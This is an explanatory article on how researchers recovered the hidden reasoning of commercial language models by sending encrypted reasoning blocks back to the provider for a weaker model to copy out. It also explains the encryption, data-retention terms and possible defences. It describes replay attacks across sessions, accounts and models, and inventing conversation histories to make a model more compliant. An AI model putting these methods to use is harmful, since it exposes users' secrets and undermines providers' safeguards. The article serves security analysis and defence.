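# Extracting hidden reasoning from proprietary language-model APIs, and what the defences prevent

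## Hidden reasoning and how it passes through an API

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google give customers their language models' private reasoning only in encrypted form. In August 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues showed in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that they could read this reasoning without breaking the encryption. They sent the encrypted text back to the company it came from, whose servers decrypted it for a weaker model, and that model copied it out.

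A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to continue a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Companies that keep their strongest models private sell access to them through an application programming interface, or API. The customer's software sends a request to the company's servers, which return the text the model wrote. Since OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, most leading models have been reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. This working is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. In it, the model restates the problem, tries approaches, checks results and drops approaches that fail, which makes its answers to hard problems in mathematics or programming much better.

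### The trace, the summary and the answer

A trace is ordinary text, made of the same tokens as the answer, but the model writes it for its own later use and often in a different style. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, quotes a recovered passage in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 plans a web page in clipped notes: "Need app.css truncated. Need maybe not need." According to OpenAI's developer guide, traces range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per response. OpenAI charges for these tokens at the same rate as visible output, even though the customer never sees them.

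The customer may see a summary of the model's reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy of the full text, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions*, an AWS guide for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud. Anthropic's current guide, *Thinking*, explains that a different model writes the summary, and that on most of the newer models the customer gets an empty field unless the request asks for a summary; no setting returns the raw reasoning.

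The recovered traces give some reason to doubt Anthropic's statement that summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues compared a summary of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning with the recovered trace, on a problem from a 2025 American mathematics competition that asks for the least possible sum of distances from a point to the corners of a pentagon. The summary describes the model starting with side lengths from the law of cosines, then moving to two right-angled triangles, then to coordinates. The trace opens by identifying the problem as a known one and giving the correct answer, 60, before any working. A customer who saw only the summary would conclude that the model had derived its answer. The researchers found a considerable number of such cases but give no rate, and their recovered text is itself a model's transcription and may contain errors. The difference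 in length is easier to establish. In a companion article on the research site of the security company Snyk, Panfilov and colleagues report that the recovered reasoning is roughly five times as long as the summaries.

### Why providers hide it

Much of the answer is distillation, the training of one model (the student) on the outputs or reasoning of another (the teacher). Companies do this with their own models to get a small, cheap one that keeps much of the ability of a large one. A competitor can do it through the API by collecting a large model's answers and training on them. A student learns by predicting the next token of its training text, so if that text includes the teacher's reasoning trace, the student can directly imitate how the teacher breaks up a problem instead of having to infer it from the answers. OpenAI uses the term "adversarial distillation" only for distillation that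 is systematic and unauthorised.

In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026), OpenAI gives two reasons for protecting reasoning traces. They can help others reproduce a model's capabilities, and they can contain information that the model withheld from its answer. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that the company later tied its concern about copying to abilities with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as those in offensive computer security. Anthropic writes only that summaries keep the benefits of thinking "while preventing misuse".

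A reasoning trace may contain dangerous detail that the answer leaves out. Companies train a model to keep such detail out of its answers, but they are wary of training its reasoning the same way, because a model that has learned to produce acceptable-looking reasoning is harder to monitor.

### One conversation, two turns

A language model has no memory between requests, so the server must give it everything it needs from the conversation each time, including its own earlier reasoning. A provider can store the reasoning traces and retrieve them when the customer returns, an option OpenAI offers. In the stateless alternative, the customer's software keeps the whole conversation and sends it again with every request. OpenAI's customers with zero data retention use this method. OpenAI promises in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) not to keep their prompts or the model's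 responses after processing. The reasoning trace then has to travel with the rest of the conversation, so it passes through the software of the customer from whom the provider wants to hide it.

In an example from OpenAI's guide, a programmer asks a model to find the likely bug in some code, then asks it to fix the bug and explain the change. In stateless mode, the exchange works as follows.

1. The programmer's software sends the first message to the server.
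2. The model writes its trace and then its answer, which names the likely bug.
3. The server encrypts the trace and returns the resulting encrypted reasoning block along with the answer, plus a summary if the request asked for one. It has no need to keep a copy of the trace.
4. The software stores everything it received, including the block.
5. When the programmer asks for the fix, the software adds this message to the stored conversation and sends all of it back, with the block unaltered.
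6. The server checks the block, decrypts it and gives the model the trace in plain text as part of its input. The model carries on from its earlier reasoning and produces a new trace, which the server encrypts in turn.

Step 6 varies with the model. OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 leave the reasoning of earlier turns out of the new input by default, whereas the GPT-5.6 models include it. Anthropic makes returning blocks mandatory only when the model uses tools. A model using a tool stops in the middle of an answer, has the customer's software do something, such as look up the weather in Paris, and then resumes with the result. Agents, models that carry out long tasks through many such calls, accumulate blocks quickly. The public agent sessions that Panfilov and colleagues collected averaged about 47 blocks each.

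The customer cannot read an encrypted block. The one that Willison printed is a long string of letters and digits beginning "gAAAAABqe6Gj", in a field named `encrypted_content`, next to an empty field where readable text would go. Anthropic's equivalent field is named `signature`. The block is decrypted before it reaches the model, so encryption protects the trace in transit and on the customer's disk but not from the model, which has to read the trace for the round trip to be useful.

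### What authenticated encryption guarantees

The provider wants two things from the block. Customers should be unable to read it, and they should be unable to edit it, because a model treats the contents as its own earlier reasoning and an edited trace would be a means of steering it. Authenticated encryption does both jobs at once. The version that matters here also covers some associated data, and cryptographers abbreviate it as AEAD, for authenticated encryption with associated data. ByteByteGo, a newsletter on software design, describes the parts of a reasoning block in these terms:

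| Part | What it is | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Key | A secret value that both encrypts and decrypts | The provider alone |
| Nonce | A value for one encryption only, so that the same trace encrypted twice gives two different results | Anyone with the block |
| Ciphertext | The trace in scrambled form | Only someone with the key |
| Authentication tag | A short check value, which the server computes with the key from the other parts | Anyone with the block, though only the key can produce a valid one |
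| Associated data | Details outside the hidden message that the tag also covers, such as a model name, a format version or a key identifier | Anyone with the block, where the provider includes them in it |

In symbols, let *K* be the key, *N* the nonce, *A* the associated data and *P* the plain text of the trace. Encryption produces a ciphertext *C* and a tag *T*:

(*C*, *T*) = Enc(*K*, *N*, *A*, *P*)

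Decryption takes the key and the other parts, and either gives back the trace or fails:

Dec(*K*, *N*, *A*, *C*, *T*) = *P* if *T* is the correct tag for *K*, *N*, *A* and *C*; otherwise an error.

Someone without *K* learns nothing useful about *P* from the block except its approximate length. If they change even one character of *N*, *A*, *C* or *T*, the tag will almost certainly no longer match and the server will refuse the block. These are strong guarantees, and nothing published in 2026 suggests that they failed. OpenAI wrote that the operators whose campaign it disrupted "did not break our encryption".

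The scheme does not establish that a block is being used in the conversation that produced it. Decryption succeeds for any intact block that the provider encrypted under that key, whether it comes from the present conversation, an earlier one or a stranger's account. The standard definition of authenticated encryption leaves the reuse of old messages to whoever designs the surrounding system, so this weakness is not a defect in the cipher.

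Associated data is the usual place to deal with the problem. The server can supply *A* afresh at each decryption, so *A* need not be sent with the block. If the server includes the customer's account number in *A* when it encrypts, and uses the requesting account's number when it decrypts, a block from another account will fail to decrypt even if nobody has altered it. This works only if the provider includes the account number. If *A* contains only a model name and a format version, the tag verifies only the block's origin and integrity. According to Panfilov and colleagues, the flaw was that the blocks' authentication covered their content but not the context in which the model had produced it.

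### How much of this is known

As of July 2026, according to Panfilov and colleagues, no provider had published a detailed description of its cryptography. Customers had less detailed documentation, such as AWS's *Thinking encryption*, another page of Amazon's guide to Claude. It says that the signature field contains the full thinking in encrypted form, that the API uses the field to verify that Claude generated the block, and that customers should send everything back unchanged. This promises a check on the block's origin but doesn't mention accounts or conversations.

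Most of the rest comes from the cryptographer Matthew Green, who spent a weekend investigating the "signature" in a model's thinking after seeing an error message about it while setting up an agent. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, Green (2026) reported three observations about the blocks from OpenAI and Anthropic. The blocks grow and shrink with the amount of reasoning. Altering any part that looks like ciphertext produces a recognisable server error. The server accepts an unaltered block even in a different session or account, and the later attack relied on this. Green published the piece on 29 May 2026 and invited others to continue the work. On 11 August, Green added an update crediting a group of European researchers with turning the idea into a working attack.

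Green labelled the diagram of the internal layout of OpenAI's block as partly a guess, based on the assumption that the block follows Fernet, a public standard for encrypted tokens. A Fernet token contains a version byte, a timestamp, a starting value for the cipher, the ciphertext and an authentication code. Willison's example supports the guess, because its first twelve characters, decoded by the Fernet rules, give the correct version byte and a timestamp on 11 August 2026, the date of the blog post. If OpenAI did use Fernet, the visible fields did not identify an account or a conversation, although the company could have put such details inside the encrypted part.

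Anthropic's block is more elaborate. Green tested a 64-byte field in it and concluded that, despite the name, it contains no digital signature. The opaque fields authenticate one another, so nobody can change one or replace it with its counterpart from another block. The nonces appear to be 12 bytes long, which suggests the cipher is AES-GCM or ChaCha20-Poly1305, both of which are common. Green thought the nonces were probably a little short but didn't say why. The usual concern is that a nonce will repeat, which damages both secrecy and the protection against forgery. If a server picks 12-byte (96-bit) nonces at random and encrypts *q* blocks under one key, the chance that two of them share a nonce is about *q*²/2⁹⁷. That is around one in nine billion after 2³² blocks (some four billion), but it grows with the square of the number of blocks. Whether Anthropic picks its nonces at random,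 or how often it changes keys, is not public.

Because blocks worked across accounts, Green inferred that each provider was "probably using a single global key" for all its customers, and Panfilov and colleagues reached the same view from their own tests. The inference is reasonable, but the observation does not prove it, because a server that kept many keys and picked the right one from an identifier in the block would behave identically from outside. The difference does not matter to someone who has stolen a block, since under either design the server decrypts it without checking which account sent it.

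Panfilov and colleagues also infer that the providers made blocks work in several contexts so that a customer could switch models in mid-conversation, or the provider could reroute a request, without losing the reasoning. Anthropic's guide partly supports this, since it documents that blocks made on one cloud platform work on another. The explanation is convincing for portability between models and platforms, but much less so for portability between customers, which none of these uses requires. The researchers themselves find it unclear why the providers had left out a user identifier, which could be checked without storing anything on the server. By late November 2026, the guides of both OpenAI and Anthropic described checks on the account and on the preceding conversation, at least for their newest models.

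### Two kinds of attacker

Panfilov and colleagues assume that anyone extracting reasoning has only an ordinary customer's access, with no insider, no access to the provider's servers and no copy of the model. The cases differ in whose block the reasoning comes from.

In first-party extraction, an account holder recovers the hidden reasoning from the account's own requests. For example, a start-up might pay for access to a leading model, ask it several thousand programming questions, and recover the traces behind the answers to train its own model. The start-up is entitled to hold the reasoning blocks and send them back. The extraction harms the provider, which wanted to keep the reasoning private.

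Third-party extraction is the recovery of hidden reasoning from someone else's encrypted blocks. For example, a developer might publish a coding agent's session log after deleting a database password from the visible text. If the model mentioned the password while reasoning, it is still in an encrypted block, and a stranger who downloads the log could recover it. The developer could not have checked the block beforehand, having no key to read it with. Coding agents can save such logs automatically. *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, a blog post about Anthropic's coding agent, describes how the program records each session to disk. Its author looked there for the model's reasoning and found a 600-character signature but no text.

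The cases can overlap. Someone who collects strangers' published logs to train a model on the reasoning in them is a third party to those strangers, but also takes the provider's reasoning, as the start-up did. The provider may never notice, because the original requests came from other people doing honest work.

When judging a defence, whose block it is matters more than what the attacker wants with it. A check that the account sending back a block is the one that produced it would stop the stranger with the developer's log, but not the start-up, which sends back its own blocks.

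## Zero data retention and where the reasoning is stored

Developers who publish a session log can leak a reasoning block only because the provider sent the block to them. If the provider had kept the trace on its own servers, the log would contain a reference number instead, which would be useless to a stranger as long as the server checked who was asking. OpenAI stores traces this way by default, but some business customers cannot accept this because their agreements bar the provider from keeping what they send.

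### What the providers promise

A zero data retention (ZDR) agreement covers both the customer's inputs and the model's outputs, with some exceptions. It appeals most to law firms, hospitals and banks, which must keep their clients' information confidential. Thieves can steal data that a provider holds, and courts can demand it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in 2025 a court hearing the *New York Times*' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect its ZDR customers, because it had never had their data.

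As of early November 2026, according to OpenAI's guide to its data controls, the company keeps ordinary API customers' prompts and responses for up to 30 days in logs that it uses to detect misuse. It separately keeps "application state", the data that a feature needs later. For the Responses API, this includes the responses themselves, which are kept for at least 30 days by default. ZDR turns off both kinds of storage for this API. OpenAI leaves prompts and responses out of the logs and treats the request's `store` setting as false, even if the customer's software has set it to true. Customers need OpenAI's approval to use ZDR, and can then choose it for a whole organisation or for single projects.

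Even under zero data retention (ZDR), the parts of the API that exist to store things, such as saved conversations, uploaded files and batch jobs, still store them. If a scan flags an uploaded image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review because the law requires it to report such material. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw a model from ZDR for particular customers after written notice. It may then keep their content for that model in encrypted logs, which its staff do not review unless the law requires it. If OpenAI sees a severe risk, it may instead keep the content that its classifiers flag, which staff may read.

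Anthropic's standard arrangement is now called Legacy ZDR. Under it, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention* as of early December 2026, the company does not store prompts or responses "at rest" after returning the response. The arrangement covers the main Claude API and the coding agent Claude Code when it runs on a business customer's API key, but not the web console or the agents whose sessions Anthropic hosts. The exceptions are broad. As of early November, Anthropic could still store content where needed to comply with the law or "combat misuse or harm", and it always kept the results of its safety classifiers. Neither company extends ZDR to consumer subscriptions.

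The strongest Claude models are a larger exception. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic kept prompts and outputs from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days on every platform, under its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. By November the rule applied to six models, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Anthropic's reason, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), was that sophisticated attacks can span many requests, which a provider can connect only if it has stored them. The DeepLearning.AI article reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on these terms. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of machine reasoning, also declined to run its verified tests on the model, because Anthropic would have stored its private questions.

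Anthropic announced an alternative on 1 September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, and it reached public beta in November. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that customers keep their conversations in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys and at their own cost, and automated systems check the conversations there for misuse. OpenAI previewed a similar scheme, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August.

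These terms do not cover Google's Gemini models, although Google also returns their reasoning in encrypted form. Google's terms apply even to Claude when Google runs it as a service on its cloud.

### Why a stored trace is stored customer content

Although the model writes the reasoning trace, a provider that stores it also stores part of the customer's prompt, because the trace repeats material from the prompt. A model looking for a bug copies the suspect lines into its reasoning, and a model drafting a contract restates the parties and their terms. When a user asks an agent to remove secrets from a project, the agent often lists them first, as Panfilov and colleagues found in published logs. Giving the customer only an identifier for the stored trace doesn't solve this, because zero data retention concerns what stays on the provider's servers.

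OpenAI's API follows the same logic. *Requests API does not support manual context management?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, describes an error a programmer received after sending back a reasoning item. The server could not find the item because it does not keep items when `store` is false. In 2025 another programmer reported the opposite restriction in *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*. The server would not return encrypted reasoning for a response it had stored. At that time, a customer could leave the trace in OpenAI's storage or receive it as an encrypted block, but not both.

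It's less clear that ZDR is why providers adopted encrypted blocks. TechTalks' *The silent data leak hidden inside encrypted reasoning traces* attributes the design to ZDR agreements. Panfilov and colleagues instead cite the overhead of storing traces on the server, and Green's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* lists ZDR as only one of several situations in which the customer's software has to carry the conversation. Anthropic's practice counts against the TechTalks account. In July 2026, Fable 5 still returned its reasoning in encrypted blocks, although the company was already keeping the model's prompts and outputs for 30 days. That safety log may be unsuitable for retrieving a trace mid-conversation, but ZDR can't explain the design of a model offered without it.

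The cost of disk space is not a convincing explanation either. Suppose a provider handles 100 million requests a day, with an average trace of 10,000 tokens and about four bytes of text per token. Each trace takes up 40 kilobytes, so a day's traces come to 4 terabytes and thirty days' traces to 120 terabytes, which a single large storage server can hold. OpenAI stores responses for 30 days by default, so it can evidently bear the expense. The software is probably the harder part, because it has to find the right trace quickly from any data centre, check who is asking and delete everything on time. ZDR means that some customers need to hold the trace themselves, and once a provider has built that option, it is simpler to use it for everybody.

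### Four designs

The table compares server storage and encrypted blocks with two designs that need neither.

| Design | Who holds the text | Who holds the key | What the provider keeps after the request | Quality over several turns | Cost and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server storage with an identifier | The provider | The provider, if it encrypts its storage | The whole trace | Full, until the provider deletes the trace | Storage, retrieval and deletion; a more complex API |
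| Encrypted block held by the customer | The customer, who cannot read it | The provider | The key | Full | Repeated uploads; careful key management |
| Reasoning deleted after each turn | Nobody | There is no key | Nothing | Lower where later steps build on earlier reasoning | Simple, but the model may have to repeat work |
| Plain-text reasoning | The customer, who can read it | There is no key | Nothing | Full | Simple, but the provider gives up secrecy |

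Panfilov and colleagues recommend server storage as a robust defence. The customer would receive a random identifier, which the server would use to look up the trace. They write that this "fundamentally precludes" replay and extraction, but that is too strong. If the server accepts the identifier in another conversation or for another model, that model receives the trace just as it would from a replayed block. The defence therefore depends on restricting where an identifier works. Storage does reliably prevent other people from holding copies, and it lets the provider delete the trace permanently, but customers lose some freedom. The programmer who could not get encrypted reasoning for stored responses complained of being unable to move a conversation to another project or resume one after 30 days.

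TechTalks compares the customer-held block to an encrypted browser cookie. A website can keep a visitor's session in a database and give the browser a session number, or it can encrypt the whole session and have the browser store it. With the second method, the server stores nothing, but the browser has to send the data with every request. If an agent's software returns all earlier blocks with each request, and each request produces one block, a session with 47 blocks requires 1 + 2 + … + 46 = 1,081 block uploads. Despite the repeated uploads, both companies also use this pattern for compaction, which shortens a long conversation into a compact record so that the model can continue it. The server returns the record and, under ZDR, keeps no copy.

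A provider that deletes the reasoning after each turn doesn't have to decide where to store it. Panfilov and colleagues note that several providers support this, and that some of Alibaba's Qwen models offer it as a setting. OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 already did nearly this, as a diagram in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* illustrates, so their users would have lost nothing from deletion when asking plain questions and getting answers.

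Deletion is harder to combine with tool use, because a tool call ends the request but not the turn. In *Responses API Context Management*, a programmer quotes OpenAI guidance that customers may discard older reasoning unless they are answering a tool call. In that case, they must return all the reasoning since the last user message. So even if reasoning is deleted after each turn, somebody has to store it while the tool runs, which may take hours. Deleting reasoning between turns may reduce the quality of answers, but we don't know by how much. OpenAI lets the GPT-5.6 models see reasoning from earlier turns by default, which suggests that the company thinks it helps. Deletion can also raise the bill, because the model may have to redo the deleted reasoning.

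Returning the reasoning to customers as plain text satisfies ZDR as easily as deleting it does, and keeps the full quality. Customers could also search a trace for passwords before publishing a log, which no encrypted design allows. OpenAI's API format, which a programmer reproduces in *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, already includes a readable field for the company's open-weight models (models that anyone can download), as well as the encrypted one. If the concern were only that customers might edit the trace, the provider could attach an authentication tag and leave the text readable. But a provider that wants to prevent distillation will reject this design.

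### Ways to soften the conflict

In practice, ZDR already allows some short-lived storage. OpenAI's listed limitations for the Responses API include background mode, which runs long jobs whose results the customer collects later and writes the response to disk for about ten minutes. Audio replies are stored for an hour. Prompt caching, which saves the model from processing the same text twice, can leave numbers computed from that text on a machine for up to 24 hours. A provider could store a trace on similar terms while the customer's tool runs, then delete it at the end of the turn. Most tool calls would then not need a block. A conversation resumed a week later would still need one, or would have to continue without its old reasoning. Anthropic has less freedom to do this than OpenAI because it promises not to store responses at rest and keeps its prompt cache only in memory.

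Customers can also choose retention for part of their work. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a workspace* explains that a ZDR customer can switch on storage for future requests in one workspace, a subdivision of its account, while its other workspaces keep ZDR. OpenAI allows the same choice by project. A bank could let a provider store traces from work on its public website but not from work on client accounts. But the bank wanted ZDR because of the client accounts, and for those the choice of design is unchanged.

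Storing reasoning traces with the customer, as new schemes do with safety data, would not reconcile the provider, which wants to hide the trace from the customer, with the ZDR customer, which wants to leave nothing with the provider. A customer with sole control of the encryption key could read the trace, while sole control by the provider would only put an encrypted block in a different location. Customer-held keys don't fully block the provider's access even to the safety data. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, the provider's software has to unlock the data to scan it, wherever it is stored, so a promise that no employee can see it is weaker than a promise that no system can. The article adds that neither company has addressed whether a court could obtain logs on a customer's servers in a suit against the AI company.

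A provider could keep only hashes, which would fit ZDR better than any option except keeping nothing. A hash is a short value computed from a text, and nobody can reconstruct a long, unpredictable text from it. If the text is short or predictable, someone who has the hash can test guesses against it, unless the provider has mixed in a secret random value. Anthropic already keeps hashes briefly for ZDR customers who use a feature that compares one request with the next. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that, after compaction, a provider keep one or a few hashes representing all the blocks of a session, so that it can check where a returned block belongs. The larger limitation is that a model can't continue its reasoning from a hash, so the customer still has to hold the blocks, although hashes can make this safer.

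### What zero data retention leaves open

ZDR binds the provider but doesn't cover copies in the customer's own logs, backups and monitoring tools. It also adds to those copies, because a customer who relies on OpenAI's storage needs to log only identifiers, whereas a ZDR customer whose software saves its conversations will also save encrypted traces of the kind that Panfilov and colleagues recovered from published logs. TechTalks concludes that providers have transferred the risk of leaks to their users while protecting their own commercial assets. That is a little unfair in the case of ZDR, since these customers asked to be the only ones holding their data, though they didn't ask to hold it in a form they can't inspect.

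The terms also do not limit who can get a block decrypted. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers accepted an intact block from any account, and a promise to delete data after processing does not prevent the server from processing the same block again for someone else.

Green was also concerned that each provider probably uses a single global key, which would leave the reasoning of all its customers "escrowed" under one secret that seldom changes. As long as the key exists, the provider can read any of last month's blocks that are sent back to it, though a ZDR customer may believe it no longer can. A thief with the key could also read blocks from any customer, but would first have to find them on the customers' own systems. Stealing the key alone would reveal nothing, so in that respect the design is safer than a central store of readable traces.

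If a customer wants encrypted reasoning erased, the provider cannot delete it from a log that somebody has already copied. It can only destroy the key. If all customers share one key, this also makes the reasoning in everyone else's saved conversations unreadable. With per-user keys, the provider could destroy one account's key without affecting the others.

Finally, a model can repeat its reasoning in its answer. ZDR doesn't prevent this because it takes effect only after the server has finished with a request, when the answer is already on its way to the sender. Storing the reasoning on the server doesn't prevent it either, because the stored trace still has to reach the model. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden" at best, and advise users never to rely on an encrypted block to keep a secret.

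## Replaying encrypted reasoning into another model

The provider's server decrypts a reasoning block for whichever model the customer names in the request, so the trace stays secret only if the server rejects the block or that model does not repeat its contents.

In cryptography, a decryption oracle is a service that decrypts what outsiders send it. A standard test of an encryption scheme gives the attacker an oracle that will decrypt anything except the message the attacker is trying to read. The scheme passes if the attacker still learns nothing about that message. In the spring and early summer of 2026, the providers' APIs did not make this exception. A server would decrypt the block the attacker wanted to read and pass the contents to a model that might repeat them.

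### Green's replays

The servers accepted blocks from other sessions and accounts, but this did not show that a model had read them. A server could decrypt and validate a block, then leave it out of the model's input. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, Green borrows a phrase from GPT-5.5 to say that the blocks might be "accepted but not semantically active".

Green tested this in many experiments with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. At one point Codex refused to continue until Green had uploaded pictures of a driving licence to an OpenAI website. The results varied widely between models. Usually the replayed block had no visible effect, but occasionally the model's answer contained something from it. In the example Green published, a model reasoned about a social security number in one session. Green replayed that block in a new session on a different account, and the same number appeared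 in the answer although nobody had asked for it.

Recovering a chosen secret was much harder. Green asked models to think about very sensitive information without revealing it, then replayed the blocks in sessions that encouraged the model to reveal as much as possible. The models mostly still followed the instruction not to reveal it. Green remained convinced that some wording would produce the secrets but could not prove it.

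These experiments may overstate how hard extraction is. If a model reasons about a secret it was told to keep, its trace probably mentions that instruction, and a second model that reads the trace may follow it. A developer whose agent finds a password while fixing a program has usually not told the agent to keep it secret.

Green reported the replays to both companies through their bug bounty programmes, along with a separate finding that the length of a model's hidden reasoning can leak information. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce the findings, and Green sent the scripts too late. Anthropic said it saw no security implications in either finding, but that it might change its documentation to warn application developers to be more careful. Panfilov and colleagues later attributed Anthropic's answer to "the providers", but by Green's account OpenAI's reply did not address whether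 the findings mattered.

Green called Anthropic's decision fine, except that it trusted application developers, but still advised both companies to stop reasoning blocks from working across sessions and accounts. Green could not say what harm would follow if they didn't, but thought it better to fix the weakness before anyone exploited it. Harm followed about five weeks after Green's post. OpenAI dates the earliest activity in the extraction campaign it later disrupted to the first week of July.

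### Three kinds of compatibility

Green's experiments mixed several kinds of replay. Panfilov and colleagues separate the kinds by what changes between the original request and the replay, and call each one a form of compatibility.

| Kind | What a customer can do | Honest use | What it permits an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-session | Send back blocks in a different order, or in a later conversation | Editing or shortening a long conversation | Inventing a conversation history, or bringing a trace into a fresh conversation to extract it |
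| Cross-user | Send back blocks from someone else's account | Continuing an agent's work from a log that another person has shared | Recovering the reasoning in strangers' blocks |
| Cross-model | Send a block from one model to another model of the same provider | Switching to a cheaper model without losing the reasoning so far | Choosing the model that is most likely to repeat the trace |

An attacker can benefit from replaying an encrypted reasoning block in an invented conversation history without reading or altering the block. The model treats the block as its own earlier reasoning, so a trace in which it agreed to help with something harmless may make it more willing to help with something harmful.

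A provider can allow or forbid cross-user and cross-model replay independently, although the researchers' description of the three forms as increasingly permissive suggests that each includes the one before. The provider could let all its models read a block but accept the block only from the account that produced it, or accept blocks from any account but only for the original model. Only third-party extraction needs cross-user compatibility, but cross-model compatibility helps both first-party and third-party attackers. If a provider removed only cross-model compatibility, attackers could still replay blocks, but they would have to persuade the model that wrote the trace to reveal it.

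### Which models could read which traces

In July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues tested pairs of models from each provider. They counted a pair as compatible only if the server accepted the trace and the receiving model interacted with its contents.

| Provider | Models in the comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable 5, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Any model could use the traces of any other, except that no other model could use Fable 5's |
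| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, o4-mini | The GPT-5.6 models could use the traces of all earlier generations |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Pro, Robotics 1.6, 3.5 Flash, 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash Lite | Any model could use the traces of any other |

The paper's abstract describes blocks as "fully compatible and interchangeable" across a provider's models, which overstates these results. Fable 5 is the main exception. A smaller one is Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did not respond to traces from the older 2.5 series.

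The results for Claude also differ from Green's. In May, Green could replay blocks across OpenAI's models, but the Claude models "got fussy about this". Green did not list the pairs of models, so the two tests may have covered different pairs. Anthropic may also have changed its servers between the tests.

Fable 5's exception let it use the traces of weaker Claude models, but they could not use its traces. A customer who moved a conversation up to Fable 5 therefore kept the earlier reasoning, while one who moved down to a cheaper model lost Fable 5's reasoning. This is a sensible compromise, because it allows the more valuable kind of switch and prevents a weak model from exposing a strong model's reasoning. Anthropic kept the arrangement for Fable 5.1. According to its developer guide, *Preserved thinking*, Fable 5.1 can read the blocks of earlier Claude models, but no earlier model can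 read Fable 5.1's. If a customer switches down, the server removes the unreadable blocks from the request before it reaches the model, without returning an error. The customer's software still has the blocks, and they become readable again if the conversation returns to Fable 5.1.

### Recovering a trace

In the Snyk article, Panfilov and colleagues illustrate the extraction with an arithmetic problem. A customer asks Claude Opus 4.8 for the largest prime divisor of 8,139,881. The model tries one prime after another, finds that the number is 1627 × 5003, and answers 5003. The customer receives the answer as readable text and the reasoning as an encrypted block. In a second session, the customer sends the unaltered block to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. Anthropic's server decrypts the block for Haiku 4.5, which copies the reasoning into its visible answer. The customer never asks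 Opus 4.8 to reveal its reasoning, only to answer a harmless question.

The researchers call the second model a decoder, although it does no decryption itself. For each provider, they looked for the weakest model that could use the traces and be induced to copy them out. For Anthropic, they used Haiku 4.5. For OpenAI, they used GPT-5.6 Luna, the least capable model that responded to traces from all the earlier models. For Google, they chose Gemini Robotics 1.6 because it could use traces from both the 2.5 and 3 series.

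### How faithful the recovered text is

A decoder is a language model, so it may leave things out, tidy the wording or invent passages. The researchers could not compare its output with the original trace, which only the provider could read. They did have the trace's length, because the API reports how many tokens a model used for its reasoning. They assumed this count is exact, since the providers bill for those tokens.

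They gave each of seventeen models 120 problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests, and noted the number of reasoning tokens that the API reported for each problem. Next they had a decoder transcribe the trace. Finally they sent the transcript as input to the model that had written the original, and noted how many tokens the API counted in it. Going back to the same model matters because two models may divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. The measure of fidelity is the ratio

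*r* = (tokens in the recovered text) / (reasoning tokens reported for the original).

A perfect copy has *r* = 1. According to the Snyk article, the median *r* was 1.00 for all three providers, and between 82% and 89% of traces came within 5% of their original length.

Matching lengths rule out the most likely failures. If the decoder had refused, *r* would be close to 0. If it had stopped halfway, *r* would be about 0.5. If it had written something like the providers' summaries, which are about a fifth as long as the recovered reasoning, *r* would be about 0.2. The decoder is also unlikely to have made up plausible reasoning, because the original lengths differed by thousands of tokens from one problem to the next, and invented text would be unlikely to match them so closely on most of the problems.

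Matching lengths do not prove that the wording is right. A decoder could replace one digit or variable name with another without changing the count, or omit one passage and repeat another of similar length. A 10,000-token trace could gain or lose 500 tokens and still come within 5%, and between 11% and 18% of the traces missed even that margin. The test also covers only one kind of problem, and the researchers capped generation at 12,000 tokens, which some traces reached. Longer traces could be harder to copy accurately.

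One GPT-5 trace, recovered through GPT-5.6 Luna with a ratio of one to one, gives better evidence about the wording. It is barely legible, with dropped words and phrases such as "We need need comply", which a paraphrasing decoder would probably have tidied up. Panfilov and colleagues note that the trace resembles oddities other researchers had already reported in the reasoning of OpenAI's models. This evidence is only suggestive, since GPT-5.6 Luna comes from the same family and may produce such oddities itself.

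Secrets in published logs are a stronger check, because the decoder could not plausibly guess an access key. The researchers recovered 704 private items from real users' logs, and 640 of them also appear in the visible conversation. If the decoder saw only the encrypted blocks, it copied at least those 640 strings correctly.

According to the Snyk article, the fidelity is "high enough that the recovered text can be treated as the original". The researchers are rightly more careful in the paper itself, where they write that they cannot guarantee an exact match with the model's private reasoning. An inexact match hardly matters for training a competing model, because a few wrong words in a long solution do little damage. It matters more for conclusions about how a model reached its answer, which may depend on a single sentence. The providers could check the match by decrypting the same blocks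 and comparing the texts, but none appears to have published such a comparison.

### The weakest compatible model

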